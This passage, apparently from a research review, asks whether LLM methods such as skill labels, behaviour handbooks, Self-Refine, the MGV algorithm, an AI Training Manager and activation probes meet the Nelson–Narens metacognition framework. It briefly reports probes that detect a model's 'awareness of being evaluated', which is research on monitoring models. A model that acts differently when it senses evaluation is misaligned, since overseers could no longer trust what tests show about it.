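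When a new problem arrives, a program picks relevant behaviours and adds them to the prompt. This cut reasoning length by up to 46% with equal or better accuracy. In another test, a model given behaviours drawn from its own earlier attempts was up to 10% more accurate than when it criticised and revised its work.

This is closer to the framework than skill labelling is, because the information comes from the model's reasoning and changes how the model reasons later. But the model gets that information by reading text that any other model could read too. The handbook also contains nothing about the current attempt, so in Nelson and Narens's terms, the model has built a library of strategies but has no estimate of how its present work is going. The program selects behaviours by the problem's topic or wording, and the researchers list the inability to fetch new ones during a long solution as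 a limitation.

The researchers also trained models on solutions that used the behaviours, so that the models no longer needed the handbook. A model trained this way gets better at the task. Its new habits belong to the object level, even though the researchers call the process that produced them metacognitive.

### Reflecting and revising

Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known revision methods, use different sources of information. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* describes Self-Refine as having a model criticise and revise its answer, and Reflexion as having a model write down lessons from task feedback and use them in later trials. If that feedback is a failed software test, it is ground-level information in Cox and Raja's sense, and using it does not require monitoring.

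Ji and colleagues offer a way to tell when revision is metacognitive. Let $u$ be something the model has produced, such as a draft answer. The system has to interpret it as a signal $z$ about how the work is going, use the signal to choose an action $a$, and, in stronger cases, carry the result into its later state $h'$:

$$u \rightarrow z \rightarrow a \rightarrow h'$$

Suppose a model has answered "Sydney" and a program then asks it to criticise and revise its answer. If the program asks for a revision regardless of the criticism, $a$ does not depend on $z$, and the model is only trying again. Ji and colleagues count repetition as contributing to self-governance only when each pass changes the system's estimate of what remains to be done. Otherwise they call it resampling or rewriting.

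Few studies of revision measure whether a model's judgment of its answer changes. Liu and colleagues report that reflection often has little effect on a model's confidence, which is odd if reflection works by updating that judgment. They also describe a study in which models with fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters could correct some of their errors when prompted to reflect, but often introduced new ones.

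Upreti and colleagues add that most loops of this kind revise a single answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated. For instance, an agent repairing a program might improve its patch several times without noticing that it is editing the wrong file.

### The framework written as equations

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* keeps much more of the framework than these methods do, but it reports no experiments. It translates Flavell's theory and the Nelson–Narens framework into algorithms for language models. It responds to a weakness in many current methods, which generate an answer and then verify it without first judging the task or choosing a strategy. A model that starts badly seldom recovers, and the paper cites a resulting accuracy loss of nearly 20%.

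For study, MGV defines the norm of study as

$$N = \rho\,(1 + \delta)$$

where $\rho$ is the performance the student wants on the day of the test and $\delta$ allows for forgetting. If she wants 0.8 and allows an extra quarter, her norm is $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. She then divides her total time $R$ among the items according to how easy she has judged each one to be, $m_j$:

$$r_j = R\,\frac{1/m_j}{\sum_k 1/m_k}$$

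A learner has 60 seconds to study two items she has rated 0.8 and 0.4. She spends 20 seconds on the easier one and 40 on the harder one. She then makes a judgment of learning for each item and stops studying any that have reached the norm.

As written, the rule gives more time to items that seem harder, whatever the choice of $R$. It therefore can't account for a result from Koriat and colleagues, in which students under time pressure spent longer on the easier sets of words.

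For retrieval, MGV splits the feeling of knowing into evidence that the answer is in memory and evidence that it is not. If there is too little evidence of either kind, the system pays closer attention to its cues. Once there is enough, it continues searching if the positive evidence is stronger and gives up if the negative evidence is. It gives an answer if its confidence passes a threshold, which falls as the search goes on:

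$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{-\alpha b}$$

Here $b$ counts the rounds so far plus the failed attempts, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the threshold falls. Suppose the woman's threshold starts at 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If her confidence in "Sydney" is 0.6, she withholds it at first. When $b$ reaches 3, the threshold has dropped to 0.59 and she says it, making the commission error that Nelson and Narens describe.

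The algorithm preserves the asymmetry between the levels, because the search receives a cue but has no access to the confidence or the thresholds. It also keeps a growing record of cues, answers and confidence from each round, which gives it an updated estimate of the object level. It drops the requirement that the levels operate simultaneously, since monitoring, generating and verifying run one at a time.

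The hardest part remains open, because the algorithm gets its feeling of knowing from functions called "feel" and "assess", and the paper acknowledges that it does not specify how a neural network would compute them. It also acknowledges that the shape of the falling threshold is its own interpretation. It contrasts this approach with a 2024 model of recall by Callaway and colleagues, who worked out when a person should stop searching by weighing the benefits of continuing against the drawbacks. Their method can explain why a threshold should fall, which MGV simply assumes. Liu and colleagues report that Oh, one of MGV's two authors, has built a working version and found that it helped with reasoning.

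### Meta levels outside the network

Some designs satisfy the framework by putting the meta level in a separate program. In Rao and Advani's AI Training Manager, GPT-5.4 receives regular reports on another model's training run. It can change settings such as the learning rate within fixed limits, but cannot alter the weights directly.

Rao and Advani tested the Manager on training runs they had deliberately set up badly. A small language model trained on too few stories did 54% better on the final validation measure with the Manager than without it. In a simulated reaching task, a robot that explored too cautiously went from 41% to 71% safe successes, and one with overly aggressive settings went from 12% to 76%. These are averages over three runs. Rao and Advani compared the Manager only with leaving the same bad settings unchanged, so the results do not establish that a language model manages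 training better than a simple rule would.

The Manager meets every assumption of the framework. It monitors the run through the reports and controls it through the settings. For each change, it records the effect it expects and later sees what happened, so its model of the run includes predictions it can correct. The training process has no model of the Manager. The Manager and the training process operate simultaneously, because training continues while GPT-5.4 is working, and the system discards replies that arrive too late.

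In this design, metacognition no longer has to be about one's own cognition. A human engineer who read the same reports and adjusted the same settings would fill the same role, but nobody would then say that the model in training had become metacognitive. Rao and Advani explicitly use the word in a functional sense for the whole system and do not claim that the trained model has any awareness of itself.

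Researchers can also put only the monitoring outside the network. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes that read six "functional metacognitive" properties from activations, including awareness of being evaluated, effort and risk. The prompts come in pairs that contain the same question and differ only in the passage introducing it. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy reached 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

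Since the framing is part of the text, a probe might succeed by detecting the framing rather than any assessment the network has made. Most of the properties were easiest to read in layers 4 to 6 of 40, before the network had processed much of the question, which fits this simpler explanation. In either case, researchers trained the probe themselves, so its success does not establish that another process in the network reads the same information.

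### Which assumptions each case keeps

In the table, "met" means the design or an experiment establishes the assumption, and "specified" means the assumption has been described but not implemented. "Untested" means the behaviour is compatible with the assumption, but nobody has shown that the assumption holds.

| Case | Separate levels | Monitoring | Control | Dynamic model | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
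| Wang and Zhao's prompt | Separate steps in one text | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Skill labels (Didolkar and colleagues, 2024) | Labelling and solving are separate steps | Absent, since labels need not depend on the solving | Labels select examples | Absent, since the list is fixed | Untested |
| Behaviour handbook (Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) | Met | Met through written reasoning | Met for later attempts | Changes only between attempts | Untested |
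| Self-Refine | Separate steps | Met for the written answer at most | Untested unless the revision depends on the criticism | Untested | Untested |
| MGV | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified |
| Harness for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Met | Self-ratings | Met by an outside program | Ratings and doubts added after each attempt | Untested |
| AI Training Manager | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

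The designs that meet most of the framework's assumptions are those in which an engineer built the meta-level. When researchers call a language model on its own metacognitive, they usually have evidence of monitoring or of a change in behaviour, but have not tested the link between the two. In an unusual set of experiments, Kumaran and colleagues tested such a link directly by steering Gemma's confidence.

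Asymmetry gets the least attention. None of the studies of prompting or revision described here checked whether the answering process already anticipates the judgment.

### Old terms for new measurements

The framework's names for particular judgments have also changed meaning. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* calls a model's retrospective confidence a "judgment of learning" (JOL), psychologists' term for a prediction about later memory. The paper defines its rating as confidence after an answer, so a careful reader can translate. But someone who reads only the name might expect findings about memory to apply, such as the delayed-JOL effect, in which people's predictions are more accurate when made after a delay. There is no reason to expect that improvement if a model waits before rating an answer that is still in its prompt.

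Using "judgments of learning" for two different abilities can also make compatible results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Huff and Ulakçı in which GPT models largely failed at judgments of learning in the original sense, which are predictions of later memory performance. The harness paper found that its "judgments of learning" were a useful guide to whether an answer was right.

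The meaning of "feeling of knowing" has shifted in a similar way. The people in Hart's experiments judged answers they had just failed to recall. The harness paper uses the term for a model's estimate of whether it can solve a problem it has not yet attempted, and Fu and colleagues use it similarly. For factual questions, this is close to the fast judgment that Nelson and Narens put at the start of a search. For a new mathematics problem, however, there may be no stored answer to have a feeling about. The estimate is then more like an ease-of-learning judgment, which a model could base on how hard the problem looks. Because these tests don't begin with a failed recall, they also leave out the puzzle that first drew psychologists to the feeling of knowing.

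The word "metacognitive" can describe an experiment better than it describes the instructions given to the model. Li and colleagues call one task in their neurofeedback study metacognitive reporting, but they begin its instructions by telling the model that it "will perform a classification task".

### Whether dropping assumptions is a fault

Nelson and Narens left room for a loose reading. They explained monitoring and control largely through examples, allowed the boundary between the levels to be fuzzy, and offered a framework for organising research instead of a mechanism. A researcher who borrows only part of it is using it much as Nelson and Narens intended. Proust also warns against strict definitions, because defining metacognition as a second-order state would settle before any experiment whether an animal can monitor its memory without representing its own thoughts.

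On functional accounts, a program can be called metacognitive if it fills the right role, whatever it is made of. Conversano (2026) contrasts these accounts with views that tie metacognition to living bodies and biological consciousness, and argues for judging systems "by what they do, not what they are". Conversano does not claim that anyone has demonstrated metacognition in a machine.

The strict side can reply that a role still has to have some content. Suppose a paper shows that a model's confidence is well calibrated and calls the model metacognitive. A reader who knows the framework will expect three further things:

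- disturbing the process that produces the answer will change the confidence
- changing the confidence will change what the model does next
- the confidence will fall when an attempt is going badly

Calibration alone supports none of these claims. If the researchers do not mean to make any of them, "calibrated" fully describes what they found. Likewise, "self-correcting" fully describes a model that improves its answers when asked to revise them.

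Daria Zakharova, at the London School of Economics, raises a similar objection that if functional self-monitoring and control of behaviour are enough for introspection, then introspection is no different from the self-regulation found throughout complex systems. Nelson and Narens's restriction to cognitive processes partly answers this, but it does not help a researcher who has shown only that some output of a model improves.

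The functional defence also sets conditions that a system must meet. Conversano's definition requires internal representation, monitoring and self-regulation, which is close to Nelson and Narens's model, monitoring and control. Ji and colleagues are stricter than Nelson and Narens in one respect. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result for later evaluation or control, whereas the spy in Nelson and Narens's comparison monitors without any power to act. Functional accounts therefore justify ignoring what a system is made of, but not assuming that something in it fills each role.

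It would also be too strict to require a study to establish every assumption of the Nelson–Narens framework before using the word "metacognitive", because most research on people would fail too. Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, for example, did not test whether their students had a dynamic model of their own memory, but psychologists rightly count the experiments as research on metacognition.

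Leaving an assumption untested is normal, and is a fault only when the conclusion depends on it. Didolkar and colleagues found that examples grouped by skill help a model solve problems, and this finding depends on none of the framework's assumptions. Their claim that the model has knowledge of its own reasoning depends on monitoring, which they did not test. A claim that a model will notice when it is failing and change course depends on monitoring, control and the link between them.

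### Naming the assumption tested

Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by stating which assumption they tested and how. If a model's confidence predicted its errors, they could report that as evidence about monitoring and add that they did not test whether the confidence affected its answers, instead of writing that the model "shows metacognition". Researchers using Cacioli's battery, for example, would then report which answers a model withdrew, but would not treat a low withdrawal rate as monitoring without control.

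Upreti and colleagues propose a single score for metacognitive monitoring in agents that combines measures including calibration, self-prediction, detecting failures and using more computation on harder tasks. An agent whose confidence is accurate but never affects what it does could get the same score as one that adjusts its effort well but cannot report how likely it is to succeed. Reporting the measures separately would distinguish the two.

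Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat a model's ratings of its effort and ability as "functional signals" that are useful for predicting failure. They state that they did not test whether the ratings come from genuine self-monitoring or from privileged access to the model's internal states.
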